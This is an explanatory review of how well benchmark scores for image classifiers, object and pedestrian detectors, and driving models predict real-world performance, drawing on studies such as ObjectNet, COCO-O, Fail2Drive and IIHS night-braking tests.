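Borji (2021) argues in *Contemplating Real-World Object Classification* that Barbu and colleagues tested the classifiers on the wrong kind of picture. Most ImageNet pictures show one object close up, while ObjectNet's often show a cluttered room, where a classifier can more easily name something other than the labelled object.

Borji drew a box around the labelled object in all 18,574 pictures from the shared classes and ran classifiers on the contents of the boxes. Accuracy was 10 to 15 points higher than Barbu and colleagues had reported for whole pictures. When he ran the whole pictures through his own code, the difference was 20 to 30 points. But his whole-picture scores were lower than theirs, possibly because they had combined the classifier's answers on several altered copies of each picture and he had not. Among the examples he gives, cropping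 helped most with bananas, raising accuracy from 27% to 70%.

Subtracting 10 to 15 points from the original drop leaves a drop of about 25 to 35. In an earlier version of the work, *ObjectNet Dataset* (2020), Borji allowed for a gain of up to 30 points and still found a gap of at least 15. Both estimates compare cropped ObjectNet pictures with uncropped ImageNet ones. Cropping ImageNet's pictures too would probably raise accuracy there and widen the gap again. However, Borji also found wrong labels in ObjectNet and dozens of objects that people struggle to recognise, such as a printer in dim light, so even an excellent classifier would score below 100%.

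Borji agrees that the models he tested do badly on ObjectNet. His objection changes the explanation for their poor results but is less help to someone who wants to use a classifier, because the boxes were drawn by a person who knew which object counted. A robot that clears tables would have to find the banana itself, and any object it missed would add to its errors.

### A much smaller fall for CLIP

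In 2019, Barbu and colleagues saw no sign that the gap between accuracy on ImageNet and on ObjectNet was closing. It has since narrowed a great deal for models that learn from pictures paired with text. *Does Progress On Object Recognition Benchmarks Improve Real-World Generalization?* (Richards, Kirichenko and colleagues, 2023) lists a large version of CLIP at 76.2% on ImageNet and 72.3% on ObjectNet, a drop of about 4 points. ResNet-152 is slightly more accurate than CLIP on ImageNet but scored 43 points lower on ObjectNet.

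The comparison is rough, because ObjectNet shares only 113 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes. CLIP chooses the written name that best matches a picture, and a short list of household objects would give it fewer wrong answers to choose from. That could explain part of the difference, but hardly all 43 points. CLIP's effective robustness on these pictures is therefore far greater than the point or so that extra training data gained on ImageNetV2.

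ObjectNet is good evidence that models with high ImageNet scores could be very poor at recognizing ordinary objects at home, but weak evidence that the best models still are. However, Richards and colleagues cite later experiments in which CLIP remained vulnerable to changes in pose, background, size and lighting, so its score on one collection of household photographs doesn't establish how well it handles unusual views in general.

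### Six practical datasets

ObjectNet tests a classifier without further training. Many developers instead take a network trained on ImageNet and train it further on images from their own task. They need to know whether a network that scores higher on ImageNet makes a better starting point.

Fang, Kornblith and Schmidt (2023), in *Does progress on ImageNet transfer to real-world datasets?*, tested this with 19 networks that scored between 57% and 83% on ImageNet. They chose six datasets that specialists had compiled for practical purposes, trained each network further on each dataset, and scored it on images held back from training. They also tuned the training settings for every network so that poor settings would not make a good network score badly.

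Across all 19 networks, higher ImageNet accuracy generally went with better results. Among the networks above 70%, the trend weakened or disappeared. The last column below gives the expected improvement, on a scale from 0 to 100, for a network that is 10 points better on ImageNet:

| Dataset | Task | Measure | Expected gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Human Protein Atlas | Identify and locate proteins in microscope images | F1 score | 2.9 |
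| Caltech Camera Traps | Name animals photographed by automatic cameras | Accuracy | 1.1 |
| SIIM-ISIC Melanoma | Detect skin cancer | Area under the ROC curve | 0.5 |
| Cassava Leaf Disease | Diagnose diseases of cassava plants | Accuracy | 0.2 |
| APTOS 2019 | Grade diabetic eye disease | Weighted kappa | 0.1 |
| EuroSAT | Classify land use in satellite images | Accuracy | 0.0 |

(The F1 score combines precision and recall. The area under the ROC curve is the chance that a model rates a random cancer as more suspicious than a random harmless spot. Weighted kappa measures agreement with the clinicians' grades and penalises large disagreements more heavily.)

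Networks that scored higher on ImageNet did little or no better at classifying images of skin cancer, cassava disease, eye disease and land seen from satellites. The satellite result means little, because every network above 60% on ImageNet already scored over 98.5% on EuroSAT, the satellite dataset, and had almost no room to improve.

The eye disease result is more informative, because there was room to improve. ResNet-50 reached a kappa of 0.896 on the competition's hidden test images, and the deeper ResNet-152, which is better on ImageNet, reached 0.890. The winning entry scored 0.936. Fang and colleagues gained about 0.03 by varying the colours and geometry of the training pictures more. The winners did this too, added 88,702 images from an older competition, and combined several models. The winner of the cassava disease competition reported 89.4% for MobileNet, a small network, and 88.8%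 for a much larger vision transformer. Combining models raised the score to 91.3%.

The link between ImageNet and melanoma results was stronger when Fang and colleagues scored the same networks by plain accuracy. Even for proteins and animals, where ImageNet accuracy helped most, the correlations were only 0.26 and 0.17, so a network a few points better on ImageNet could easily do worse on those tasks.

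Fang and colleagues found a strong correlation when they applied the same procedure to CIFAR-10, which has only ten classes, so a small number of classes does not explain the weak link on these datasets. They suspect that the source of the pictures matters. Earlier research had found a close link between ImageNet accuracy and results on 12 other datasets, but the pictures in those datasets all came from the web, as ImageNet's did, while the pictures in these six did not.

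Among networks scoring above 70% on ImageNet, differences of up to 13 points corresponded to only about a tenth of a point on eye disease, a serious limit on the view that rankings carry over. ImageNet scores were still useful for ruling out very weak networks such as AlexNet, but they were a poor guide for choosing between good ones. On every dataset except EuroSAT, a network's average score on the other practical datasets added information that its ImageNet score lacked. A clinic would do better to compare networks on medical images than on ImageNet.

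Fang and colleagues tested the animal classifiers at camera sites that had also supplied training pictures, and they split the eye images at random, so the experiment does not measure how far scores would drop in deployment. Scores could be lower in a new forest or clinic, and the ranking might also change.

### Homes in different regions

An average score can also hide which people get most of the errors. Richards and colleagues tested 98 models on two collections of household objects that people had photographed themselves. DollarStreet has about 38,000 images from 54 countries, and GeoDE has about 61,000 from six regions. For each model, they measured disparity as the largest difference in accuracy between any two regions:

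Δ = max |Pᵢ − Pⱼ|,

where Pᵢ is the accuracy in region i. Accuracy was highest in Europe and lowest in Africa.

ResNet models had an average disparity of 14.5 points on DollarStreet and 5.0 on GeoDE. The best CLIP model did well on ObjectNet, but its disparities were larger, at 17.0 and 6.5 points. A phone app for blind people with a 17-point disparity would misname 17 more objects out of every hundred in African homes than in European ones.

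Progress on DollarStreet was also slower than on other test sets. Each point gained on ImageNet came with 1.46 points on ObjectNet but only 0.53 on DollarStreet. ImageNet accuracy was still a good guide to which model would do best overall on DollarStreet, with an R² of 0.93 for average accuracy, but not to how much better that model would be. This was especially true in Africa, where accuracy improved at little more than half the European rate.

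On DollarStreet, the disparity in accuracy between regions more than tripled from the weakest models to the strongest. Part of this increase is arithmetic, because a model that recognises almost nothing scores about the same everywhere and so has a small disparity. The best CLIP model's disparity was only 2.5 points larger than the average ResNet's. On GeoDE, accuracy rose at similar rates across regions, and higher ImageNet accuracy did not predict a smaller disparity. Better models did not remove the disparity on either dataset, but it grew only on DollarStreet.

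Richards and colleagues found that neither larger models nor more training images reduced disparity. Larger models had wider disparities on average, but the uncertainty was too great to establish a trend. Most methods for making models more robust reduced disparity on one collection and increased it on the other. The exception was AugMix, which mixes altered copies of the training images and reduced disparity by 1.9 points on GeoDE and 0.9 on DollarStreet.

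Choosing the training pictures more carefully worked better. DINOv2, a moderately sized model trained on curated data, had the smallest disparity on GeoDE, at 2.5 points. Richards and colleagues also retrained only the last layer of an ImageNet model on DollarStreet's training pictures. Its disparity on DollarStreet fell from 17.1 points to 5.5, and its average accuracy rose from 23% to 77%. Much of that rise may reflect that the model had learned DollarStreet's own list of classes. The results on GeoDE are more convincing because it supplied no training pictures. Disparity there fell from 4.9 points to 1.6, and accuracy rose from 65% to 77%. At least some of the regional disparity therefore comes from how a model uses its visual features, and developers can reduce it by retraining only the last layer if they have pictures from the places where people will use the system.

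### Recognition by overall shape

In September 2026, Mugihiko Kato, Biyu He and colleagues published a study in *iScience* comparing what people and more than 200 neural networks rely on to recognise objects. According to *KI hat gravierende Schwächen beim Erkennen von Formen*, a report by the news agency dpa-AFX, they altered 240 pictures from 48 everyday categories. Some became black silhouettes. Others became patches of texture, such as fur, with no outline, or rows of small objects that filled the picture and destroyed the usual outline.

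No network matched the human pattern of successes and failures across all conditions. When only the silhouette could identify the object, the networks did consistently worse than people. In a follow-up experiment, the researchers filled the outlines of animals and objects with small crosses. People still named a cat or a butterfly easily, but most networks gave answers such as "crossword puzzle", "window grille" and "chain mail". Models trained on images together with text were much closer to people overall, but lost that advantage when the researchers disrupted the overall shape or tested shape alone.

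Deutschlandfunk's *Menschen sind noch deutlich besser in Bilderkennung als KI-Programme* (2026) connects the findings to robots and self-driving cars, which have to work in fog, at dusk and when something hides part of an object. People often rely on a rough outline in those conditions. The connection is plausible but indirect, because an image of a cat filled with crosses is very different from a foggy street, and a car's detector also learns from road scenes. The experiment identifies a weakness that developers should test for on the road, but it does not estimate how often that weakness would cause a detector to miss an object.

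*Three-dimensional shape cues affect human and artificial recognition systems differently* (2026) reports a related test with pictures that combined the outline of one object with the surface texture of another. Five leading networks named the object by its shape in 35% of trials and by its texture in 27%. People got the shape right in 87% of trials. The experimenters told people whether to judge by shape or by texture, but gave the networks no such instruction. This is unlikely to explain the whole difference, because people's score for shape alone was well above the networks' combined score for shape and texture.

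Current commercial systems seem to do better with familiar objects. Psychologists at the University of Auckland gave ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini clinical vision tests, with pictures such as the outline of a banana and the silhouette of a bear. In *Blindspots in AI vision revealed in study* (2026), Katherine Storrs, the senior researcher, calls them "excellent at recognising objects" but bad at comparing line lengths or unfamiliar shapes. A robot may therefore recognise a cup but misjudge whether it fits on a shelf.

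Researchers disagree about how general the weakness with shape is. The idea that networks rely mainly on texture became popular after a 2019 experiment with conflicting shapes and textures. A team from Trento and BIFOLD, a research institute in Berlin, argues that the experiment's design had conceptual and methodological flaws. Kayyam (2026), in *CNNs Don't See Shape*, argues that the reliance on texture is built into purely feed-forward convolutional networks and that more data will not fix it. *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025) rejects the choice between shape and texture, and recommends designs that combine local texture with the arrangement of the whole object. Image-text models did better in the *iScience* experiment, which suggests that training can make a large difference, though they still showed the weakness when the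 outline was the only cue.

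## COCO detectors and the people they miss

A car or robot that works near people has to know where each person is, so it needs an object detector, not just a classifier. Researchers usually compare detectors by their average precision (AP) on COCO's everyday photographs. AP summarizes a detector's general quality reasonably well, but it gives people little weight and doesn't show how many of them the detector misses. One widely used detector, at an ordinary setting, misses more than a third of the people in COCO's validation photographs.

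### How COCO computes the score

A detector returns a list of boxes, each with a class name and a confidence between 0 and 1. COCO's scoring program compares these boxes with the labelled ones using intersection over union (IoU), the area two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. Suppose the labelled box around a person is 40 pixels wide and 100 tall, and the detector's box is the same size but 8 pixels too far to the right. The boxes share 32 × 100 = 3,200 pixels and cover 4,800 in total, so the IoU is 0.67.

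A detection counts as right if its IoU with a labelled object of the same class reaches a chosen threshold. A second box on the same person counts as wrong. For each class, the program ranks the detections from all the test images by confidence, then works down the list and calculates precision and recall at each step. Take a test with four people and four detections:

| Rank | Detection | Precision so far | Recall so far |
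| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Right | 1/1 = 100% | 1/4 = 25% |
| 2 | Right | 2/2 = 100% | 2/4 = 50% |
| 3 | Wrong | 2/3 = 67% | 2/4 = 50% |
| 4 | Right | 3/4 = 75% | 3/4 = 75% |

AP is the area under the curve of precision against recall. Before measuring it, the program smooths the curve by giving each level of recall the best precision available at that level or any higher one. Here precision is 1 up to a recall of 0.5, then 0.75 up to a recall of 0.75, and 0 after that because the detector never finds the fourth person:

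AP = 0.5 × 1 + 0.25 × 0.75 + 0.25 × 0 ≈ 0.69.

The program repeats the calculation at ten IoU thresholds, from 0.50 to 0.95 in steps of 0.05, and averages the results. It then averages over the 80 classes. Papers usually give the final figure on a scale from 0 to 100.

### What the average hides

COCO's main score is the mean of a detector's average precision (AP) on 80 classes, all weighted equally. If AP on "person" falls by 20 points, the mean falls by 20/80 = 0.25 points, and a one-point gain on each of 20 other classes, such as toasters and hair driers, would cancel the loss. "Person" gets no extra weight even though people are by far the most common objects in COCO, with about 262,000 of the roughly 860,000 labelled boxes in the training set.

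COCO scoring also doesn't account for distance. Papers often add separate scores for small, medium and large objects, but the scoring program sorts objects by their area in pixels. Missing a person two metres away lowers the score as much as missing someone farther away in the same size class.

AP also combines results from every confidence setting, but a car has to use one. The detector in the example has an AP of 0.69 whichever setting the car uses. If the car acts only on the two most confident boxes, it raises no false alarms but misses half the people. If it acts on all four, it misses one person and raises one false alarm.

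These features can also make a detector look worse than it is. The box that was 8 pixels off passes at only four of the ten thresholds, though it would probably be accurate enough for a car to brake. A detector that found every person with boxes of that quality, and raised no false alarms, would have an AP of only 40 on "person", so AP is not the percentage of people a detector finds.

### COCO detectors on other pictures

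*Complementary datasets to COCO for object detection* (Borji, 2022) presents two image collections for testing whether detectors perform as well on photographs from other sources as they do on COCO. One is built from OpenImages, a larger set of web photographs, and the other from ObjectNet's pictures of objects in people's homes. EfficientDet, a strong detector trained on COCO, scored 51.2 on COCO, 44.0 on the OpenImages pictures and 23.9 on the ObjectNet ones.

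The last figure probably overstates the fall. Borji labelled only one object in each ObjectNet picture, so a correctly detected laptop could count as a false alarm if only the table under it had a box. When several chairs stood together, he tried to draw one box around them all, so a detector that boxed each chair separately would not match the label. Missing labels may also have inflated the errors on the OpenImages pictures, where the most common mistake was to report an object where none was labelled. Borji left people out of the OpenImages set to keep it balanced, and ObjectNet has no "person" class, so neither result applies directly to pedestrians.

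Mao, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *COCO-O*, collected 6,782 pictures that include all 80 classes. They searched the web for combinations such as "cartoon + dog + car" and sorted the results into six groups: bad weather, paintings, handmade objects, cartoons, tattoos and sketches. These are some of the AP scores:

| Detector | COCO | COCO-O average | COCO-O weather |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Faster R-CNN with ResNet-50 | 37.4 | 16.4 | 25.1 |
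| Faster R-CNN with ResNet-101 | 39.4 | 19.1 | 30.3 |
| Faster R-CNN with PVTv2-B2 | 45.6 | 24.9 | 37.8 |
| DETR | 42.0 | 17.1 | 30.0 |
| Deformable DETR | 44.5 | 18.5 | 30.2 |

The basic Faster R-CNN lost more than half its score on average, but much of that loss came from sketches and tattoos, which matter little for driving. In rain, snow and fog it lost about a third. With PVTv2-B2, a newer network for extracting visual features, the loss in bad weather was 17%.

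Mao and colleagues fitted a line to eleven older detectors and used it to calculate effective robustness:

effective robustness = AP on COCO-O − 0.45 × AP on COCO.

Each extra point on COCO came with less than half a point on COCO-O, whereas each extra point of accuracy on the original ImageNet came with slightly more than a point on ImageNetV2.

Rankings were also less reliable than on ImageNetV2. Deformable DETR beat Faster R-CNN with ResNet-101 by 5 points on COCO, but scored about the same as it in bad weather and slightly worse over the six groups. That 5-point lead is far larger than the differences that could be due to chance on ImageNet. This suggests that even a clear lead on a benchmark may not carry over to real-world use, though sketches and tattoos are an extreme test.

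Some changes in training helped. Training Faster R-CNN on pictures with altered artistic styles raised its COCO-O score from 16.4 to 20.4 while lowering its COCO score by only 0.7 points. The largest gains came from more data. EVA, a model with about a billion parameters and very large training sets, ranked first among 53 leading detectors. Mao and colleagues warn that such models may already have seen cartoons and sketches in training, in which case COCO-O no longer measures how well they perform on unfamiliar pictures.

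### Whether the detector found everyone

Someone standing in front of a machine needs the detector to find them. In *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction*, Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch (2026) use a stricter test than AP. They call an image unsafe if the detector misses even one person, and they ignore every other class. A person counts as found if a box with a confidence of at least 0.5 overlaps them with an IoU of at least 0.5.

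In a test on the 2,693 COCO validation images that contain people, YOLOv8l, a fast detector released in 2023, found 64.3% of the 10,777 people and missed about 3,850. These images contain four people on average. If every image had exactly four and the misses were independent, the detector would find everyone in only 17% of images (0.643⁴). The true share is probably higher, because misses tend to cluster in crowded scenes.

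The 64.3% is not an estimate of how many pedestrians a car would miss, because COCO includes people who are tiny, far away or mostly hidden behind others, and a developer could find more of them by accepting boxes with lower confidence, though this would also produce more false alarms. But the result shows that a detector with a respectable COCO score can still miss many people, even when the test pictures come from the same source as the training pictures.

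On COCO-O, YOLOv8l found only 29.1% of people on average, with 9.5% of those in tattoos and 13.2% of those in cartoons. In the bad-weather pictures it found 66.1%, slightly more than on COCO itself. Fog and snow may still have made these people harder to find than they would have been on a clear day, since pictures that come up in a search for "snow" may show people more prominently than COCO's do. A web search for bad weather is therefore a poor substitute for filming the same street in different conditions.

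Zimmermann and colleagues also built a monitor to predict when the detector has missed someone. It combines YOLOv8l's internal features with those of DINO, a general-purpose vision model, and compares the result with DINO's description of the image. If the two differ too much, the monitor rejects the image. The researchers set it to wrongly reject about 5% of the images in which the detector had found everyone.

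Recall rose from 64.3% to 84.5% among the COCO images that the monitor accepted, but only because the monitor discarded many of the images in which the detector had missed people. A car could respond to a rejected image by slowing down, but the detector would still miss 15.5% of the people in the accepted images, with no warning. The monitor helped less on unfamiliar images, where recall rose from 66.1% to 71.4% in bad weather and from 29.1% to 34.2% across all of COCO-O. The paper's conclusion gives a figure of about 85% for unfamiliar images too, which its own results contradict.

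### Objects lost in further training

Few developers use a COCO detector unchanged. They usually fine-tune a broadly trained one, which means training it further on a small set of pictures from their own task. In *Losing the name before the box*, Bui, Moon and colleagues (2026) measured how this affects the detector's ability to find objects outside that task.

In one experiment, researchers fine-tuned OWLv2, a detector that identifies objects by matching them to written names, on 22 classes of tabletop objects, using 185 of 247 images for training. Its AP on the new task rose from 63.8 to 79.8, but its AP on 21,861 COCO objects from other classes fell from 55.6 to 7.2.

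AP does not distinguish between an object the detector failed to locate and one it located but misnamed. To separate the two, Bui and colleagues took the detector's 300 highest-ranked candidate boxes in each image and ignored their names. Before fine-tuning, 98% of the objects matched at least one of these boxes at an IoU of 0.5. Afterwards, the share averaged 78% over five training runs but varied widely between them. OWLv2 had mostly lost the ability to name the objects and, to a lesser extent, the ability to locate them. At a stricter IoU of 0.7, the share fell from 90% before fine-tuning to 38% after it, so many of the boxes that still matched at 0.5 fitted poorly.

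Three other detectors also lost 1 to 18 points of coverage at an IoU of 0.5 on the tabletop task and on a task with car parts and damage. YOLOX still produced boxes around most of the objects but ranked them too low. On the tabletop task, its loss shrank from 10.5 points to 0.8 when Bui and colleagues counted all 8,400 of its candidate boxes instead of the top 300. A robot whose later software receives only the top-ranked boxes would still miss the low-ranked objects.

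The developer's own test contains only the new classes, so it cannot measure how well the detector still covers other objects. Bui and colleagues varied how much of the network they retrained, and retraining more of YOLOX improved its accuracy on the new task but reduced its coverage of other objects. As a result, the more accurate of two fine-tuned YOLOX versions also had better coverage in only 12% to 21% of pairs.

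They recovered some coverage in all six combinations of detector and task they tried by averaging the network's parameters from before and after fine-tuning, with a weight of one quarter on the originals. This lowered AP on the new task by at most 2.5 points. They also recommend testing a detector on the old classes before and after fine-tuning.

Bui and colleagues do not give separate results for people, and a developer who needs to detect people would normally include them in the new classes. The greater danger comes from objects the developer did not think to include. A warehouse robot retrained to detect pallets, boxes and workers might no longer detect a dog, and testing would not reveal the problem because the test set would contain no dogs.

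### Pedestrian detectors in another city

Detectors for cars are usually trained on street scenes, which should prepare them better than COCO's mixture of kitchens and sports fields. Even so, a detector trained on images from one place can do much worse in another. Hasan, Liao and colleagues (2020), in *Generalizable Pedestrian Detection*, trained detectors on one driving dataset and tested them on another. Their datasets included Caltech, which is video from a car in Los Angeles, and CityPersons, which has images from 27 cities in Germany and neighbouring countries.

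Researchers score these datasets by miss rate, the share of pedestrians that a detector fails to find. The usual figure averages the miss rate over settings that allow between one false alarm per hundred images and one per image. It covers pedestrians who are at least 50 pixels tall and at least 65% visible. These are the miss rates, as percentages, so lower is better:

| Detector | Caltech test, trained on Caltech | Caltech test, trained on CityPersons | CityPersons test, trained on CityPersons | CityPersons test, trained on Caltech |
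| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BGCNet (pedestrians only) | 4.1 | 10.2 | 8.8 | 41.4 |
| CSP (pedestrians only) | 5.0 | 12.1 | 11.0 | 43.7 |
| ALFNet (pedestrians only) | 6.1 | 17.8 | 12.0 | 47.3 |
| Cascade R-CNN (general) | 6.2 | 8.8 | 11.2 | 36.5 |
| Faster R-CNN (general) | 9.7 | 11.8 | 16.4 | 40.8 |

CSP missed 5% of Caltech's pedestrians when it had trained on Caltech and 12% when it had trained on CityPersons. The test images were the same both times, so the difference must come from the training data rather than from harder images, which might explain lower scores on COCO-O or ObjectNet.

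The losses were much larger in the other direction, where detectors trained on Caltech had miss rates of 36% to 47% on CityPersons. Hasan and colleagues attribute this to Caltech's sparse data, which contains only 1,273 different people and averages fewer than one per image. A detector with a 5% miss rate on Caltech's own test could therefore miss more than 40% of pedestrians in European cities.

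The ranking of the detectors also changed. BGCNet outperformed Cascade R-CNN on both datasets when the training and test images came from the same dataset, but fell behind it when they came from different ones. Hasan and colleagues argue that specialists had tuned their pedestrian detectors too closely to particular benchmarks, for instance by fixing the proportions of the boxes. To test this, they compared a version of Faster R-CNN adapted for pedestrians with the plain version. After training on CityPersons, the adapted version was better on CityPersons (15.4% against 24.1%) but worse on Caltech (21.1% against 17.6%). But the adapted version was better when both were trained on Caltech and tested on CityPersons, so over-specialised design explains only part of the pattern.

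Broader training data helped on Caltech but not on CityPersons, a more demanding test. Cascade R-CNN had a miss rate of 6.2% on Caltech after training on Caltech itself, but 3.4% after training on CrowdHuman, a set of web pictures with about 23 people in each. On CityPersons, its miss rate was 11.2% after training on that benchmark's own street scenes and 15.1% after training on CrowdHuman.

Combining the two kinds of data worked best. Hasan and colleagues trained Cascade R-CNN first on Wider Pedestrian, a set of 90,000 surveillance and street images, and then on EuroCity Persons, which covers 31 European cities. Its miss rate was 9.7% on CityPersons and 2.5% on Caltech, although it had trained on neither. Both rates were lower than those of the same detector trained on the matching dataset. This is good evidence that developers can greatly reduce the loss of accuracy in a new place without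 collecting pictures there. The detector's miss rate on Caltech was still nearly three times the human miss rate of about 0.9%.

That improvement did not extend to every pedestrian. These are Cascade R-CNN's miss rates on Caltech, as percentages:

| Pedestrians | Trained on Caltech | Trained on Wider Pedestrian, then EuroCity Persons |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Standard test | 6.2 | 2.5 |
| 20% to 65% visible | 55.3 | 31.0 |
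| 50 to 75 pixels tall | 7.4 | 9.9 |

The wider training more than halved the standard miss rate, but the detector became slightly worse at finding small pedestrians, who are usually farther away. It still missed almost a third of largely hidden pedestrians, such as someone stepping out from behind a parked car. Both groups matter for braking, because a car has to detect distant pedestrians early enough to stop and has very little time to react when someone emerges from cover.

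### Braking for a dummy in reflective clothing

Hasan and colleagues used only the daytime images from EuroCity Persons, but most fatal pedestrian crashes in the United States happen at night. The 2018 crash in Tempe, Arizona, in which an Uber test car killed a woman crossing the road, also happened at night. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers, has tested how cars on sale perform in the dark. Its tests cover whole vehicles, including their sensors, software, headlights and brakes, rather than COCO models. The results do not identify the detector in each car or the data used to train it.

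Kidd and Spivey (2024) tested three 2023-model cars in *A case study of nighttime pedestrian automatic emergency braking performance*, and IIHS publicised the results in January 2025. Each car approached at 40 km/h (25 mph) while an adult-sized dummy crossed the road. The dummy wore black, white, black with a reflective jacket, or black with reflective strips placed to show the movement of a walking body. The researchers lit the crossing at 0, 10 or 20 lux. The US government recommends 20 lux, according to the workplace safety magazine Safety+Health.

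The Honda CR-V hit the dummy in 84% of trials and the Mazda CX-5 in 88%. The Subaru Forester hit it in 2%, stopping completely in all but one trial. Neither the Honda nor the Mazda slowed for the dummy in reflective strips. Planetizen (2025), a planning news site, reported that the Honda also hit the dummy in the reflective jacket. Road workers wear similarly arranged reflective strips so that drivers will notice them.

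Lighting had an inconsistent effect. With the dummy in black and no street lighting, the Honda did not slow on low beams but cut its speed by 40% on high beams. The Mazda cut its speed by 30% on low beams and 68% on high beams. Street lighting helped both cars to some extent when the dummy wore black. Kidd and Spivey suggest that the hardware may be inadequate or that the detection software works poorly when pedestrians' appearance changes at night. The Subaru, a production car of the same year, handled nearly all of these conditions.

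IIHS had already rated the Honda's night-time pedestrian braking "advanced" in a standard test, one level below the Subaru's "superior", according to Carrier Management (2025), an insurance trade journal. It had not rated the Mazda. The Honda's rating came from different trials, so the results are not directly comparable, but a buyer who relied on it would not have expected the car to hit the dummy in most of the later trials.

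Imperfect systems can still prevent crashes. IIHS's *High-visibility clothing may thwart pedestrian crash prevention sensors* reports that automatic braking reduces pedestrian crashes by 27% overall but has a negligible effect on dark roads. These cars also have a driver watching the road as a backup, which a driverless car lacks.

IIHS now gives more weight to night performance in its ratings, and carmakers are working to improve it. But the dummies in the standard test wear black shirts and blue trousers, so a carmaker could raise its rating without making its cars stop for a road worker wearing reflective strips.

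## Driving models in recorded data, in simulators and in a car park

Finding a pedestrian only helps if the car then slows down or steers away. Many researchers now train one model to turn camera images into a planned path, and score its driving instead of its detection. They test these models on recordings of human drivers, in simulators and occasionally in real cars. On one popular set of recordings, a model that received no camera images scored about as well as the leading models. In a simulator, the success rates of seven models fell by 22.8% on average when researchers added obstacles and situations that were missing from the standard scenarios.

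### Scoring against a recorded drive

In open-loop testing, researchers replay a recorded drive and have the model predict where the car should go over the next few seconds. They compare the prediction with the path the human driver took. The model never controls the car, so whatever the model predicts, the next images come from the human's path. This method has the advantage of using real streets and traffic, which simulators reproduce imperfectly.

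The usual score is the average distance between the predicted and recorded positions. KE:SAI's *Making Progress Measurable* (2026), from a research group that develops driving models, explains how this score can favour the wrong path. A recording shows only one of several safe ways to drive. Suppose the human drove straight ahead at 10 metres per second. A model that stays in the lane at 8 metres per second will be 2, 4 and 6 metres behind after one, two and three seconds, an average error of 4 metres. A model that keeps up with the human but drifts sideways by a metre every second may be about to leave the road, yet its average error is only 2 metres.

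### A planner without cameras

In *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2023) tested how much driving models rely on their cameras, using nuScenes, a popular collection of recorded drives. "Ego status" means the car's own speed, acceleration and rotation. Their Ego-MLP is a small network that receives only these measurements and a driving command, such as "turn left".

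They compared it with UniAD and VAD, two much more complex models that use cameras, and with a rule that continues straight ahead at the current speed. These are averages over predictions up to three seconds ahead, and lower is better in every column:

| Planner | Cameras | Car's own motion | Distance from human path (metres) | Collisions (%) | Road-edge crossings (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
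| Ego-MLP | No | Yes | 0.35 | 0.37 | 2.93 |
| Straight ahead | No | Yes | 0.83 | 1.08 | 8.62 |
| VAD | Yes | Yes | 0.37 | 0.33 | 2.47 |
| VAD | Yes | No | 1.25 | 1.09 | 3.82 |
| UniAD | Yes | Yes | 0.46 | 0.37 | 1.59 |
| UniAD | Yes | No | 1.03 | 0.77 | 1.93 |

Ego-MLP did about as well as the best camera models on the two standard measures, distance from the human path and collisions. Without information about the car's motion, both UniAD and VAD strayed further from the human path than the straight-ahead rule did. The main reason is that 73.9% of nuScenes is straight driving, where a car can usually carry on as it was, so a model can use the car's own speed as a shortcut to a good score.

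Li and colleagues then gave VAD blank images. Its object detection score dropped to zero, but its average distance from the human driver's path rose only from 0.37 to 0.46 metres. They describe its planning as largely unaffected, which is fair for distance. But collisions rose from 0.33% to 0.54% and road-edge crossings from 2.47% to 3.71%, so VAD was making some use of its cameras.

When the researchers halved the speed reported to VAD, its distance error jumped to 3.19 metres. They see this sensitivity as a safety risk. It is weaker evidence than the result with blank images, because any planner that relies on its reported speed will predict a shorter path when that speed is halved.

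The last column of the table shows the share of predicted paths that cross the edge of the road, a measure that Li and colleagues introduced. It separates the planners better. Ego-MLP crossed the edge nearly twice as often as UniAD with motion data, and the straight-ahead rule more than five times as often. This measure also has a loophole, since a car that stays still never leaves the road. When the researchers set VAD's reported speed to zero, it predicted almost no movement and its crossings fell to 1.23%.

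Two further results show how an average can lead developers to the wrong choice. Li and colleagues added a map-reading task to a simple camera planner, and its collision rate fell from 2.25% to 0.78% in turns but rose from 0.40% to 0.91% on straight roads. Only about 13% of the test scenes involve turning, so the overall collision rate rose, and a developer choosing by that figure would have rejected the version that was safer in turns. UniAD normally includes a final step that moves the planned path away from other road users, which reduced collisions from 0.62% to 0.51% but raised road-edge crossings from 1.72% to 7.83%.

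### Letting the model steer

In closed-loop testing, the model's decisions move the car and change the images it receives next. Suppose a model steers 10 centimetres too far left at every step. In an open-loop test the error stays at 10 centimetres, because each new image was recorded from the human driver's position. In a closed-loop test the car could be 1.5 metres off after 15 steps, and its cameras would then show views that rarely occur in recordings of careful drivers.

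Closed-loop tests can also expose the copycat problem, in which a model learns to repeat the car's previous action instead of responding to the road. KE:SAI's *Learning to Drive in a Day* (2026) still lists this as one of two key challenges in training driving policies.

NAVSIM, a benchmark that KE:SAI describes as its attempt to fix the distance score, is a compromise between the two kinds of test. It uses real recordings, but simulates a few seconds of the model's planned path and scores that path on safety, comfort and progress. The model cannot change its plan during those seconds, so NAVSIM does not test whether the model can recover from its own mistakes.

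For full closed-loop tests, most researchers use CARLA, a driving simulator with virtual towns, traffic and sensors. Bench2Drive, a popular CARLA benchmark, has 220 short routes covering 44 kinds of scenario, such as a parked car blocking the lane. But researchers usually train and test models on the same kinds of scenario with the same virtual objects, so a model can succeed by memorising details such as the layout of CARLA's roadworks.

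### Matched routes with one change

*Fail2Drive* (Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz, 2026) measures this problem in CARLA with 200 routes in 100 matched pairs. Both routes in a pair follow the same road with the same traffic, but one uses a standard CARLA situation and the other a new one. The 17 new kinds of scenario include animals crossing the road, stop signs partly covered by snow, and cars parked at odd angles. Routes average 219 metres, so researchers can usually trace a failure to a single event.

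Two scores matter here. The driving score combines how much of the route the car completes with penalties for crashes and traffic offences. The success rate is the share of routes it completes without any. These are the success rates, as percentages averaged over three runs:

| Model | Input | Standard routes | Changed routes | Relative fall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| TCP | One camera | 39.1 | 31.4 | 19.7 |
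| UniAD | Six cameras | 36.3 | 27.6 | 24.0 |
| Orion | Six cameras | 52.0 | 46.0 | 11.5 |
| HiP-AD | Six cameras | 70.7 | 56.7 | 19.8 |
| SimLingo | One camera | 79.3 | 55.0 | 30.6 |
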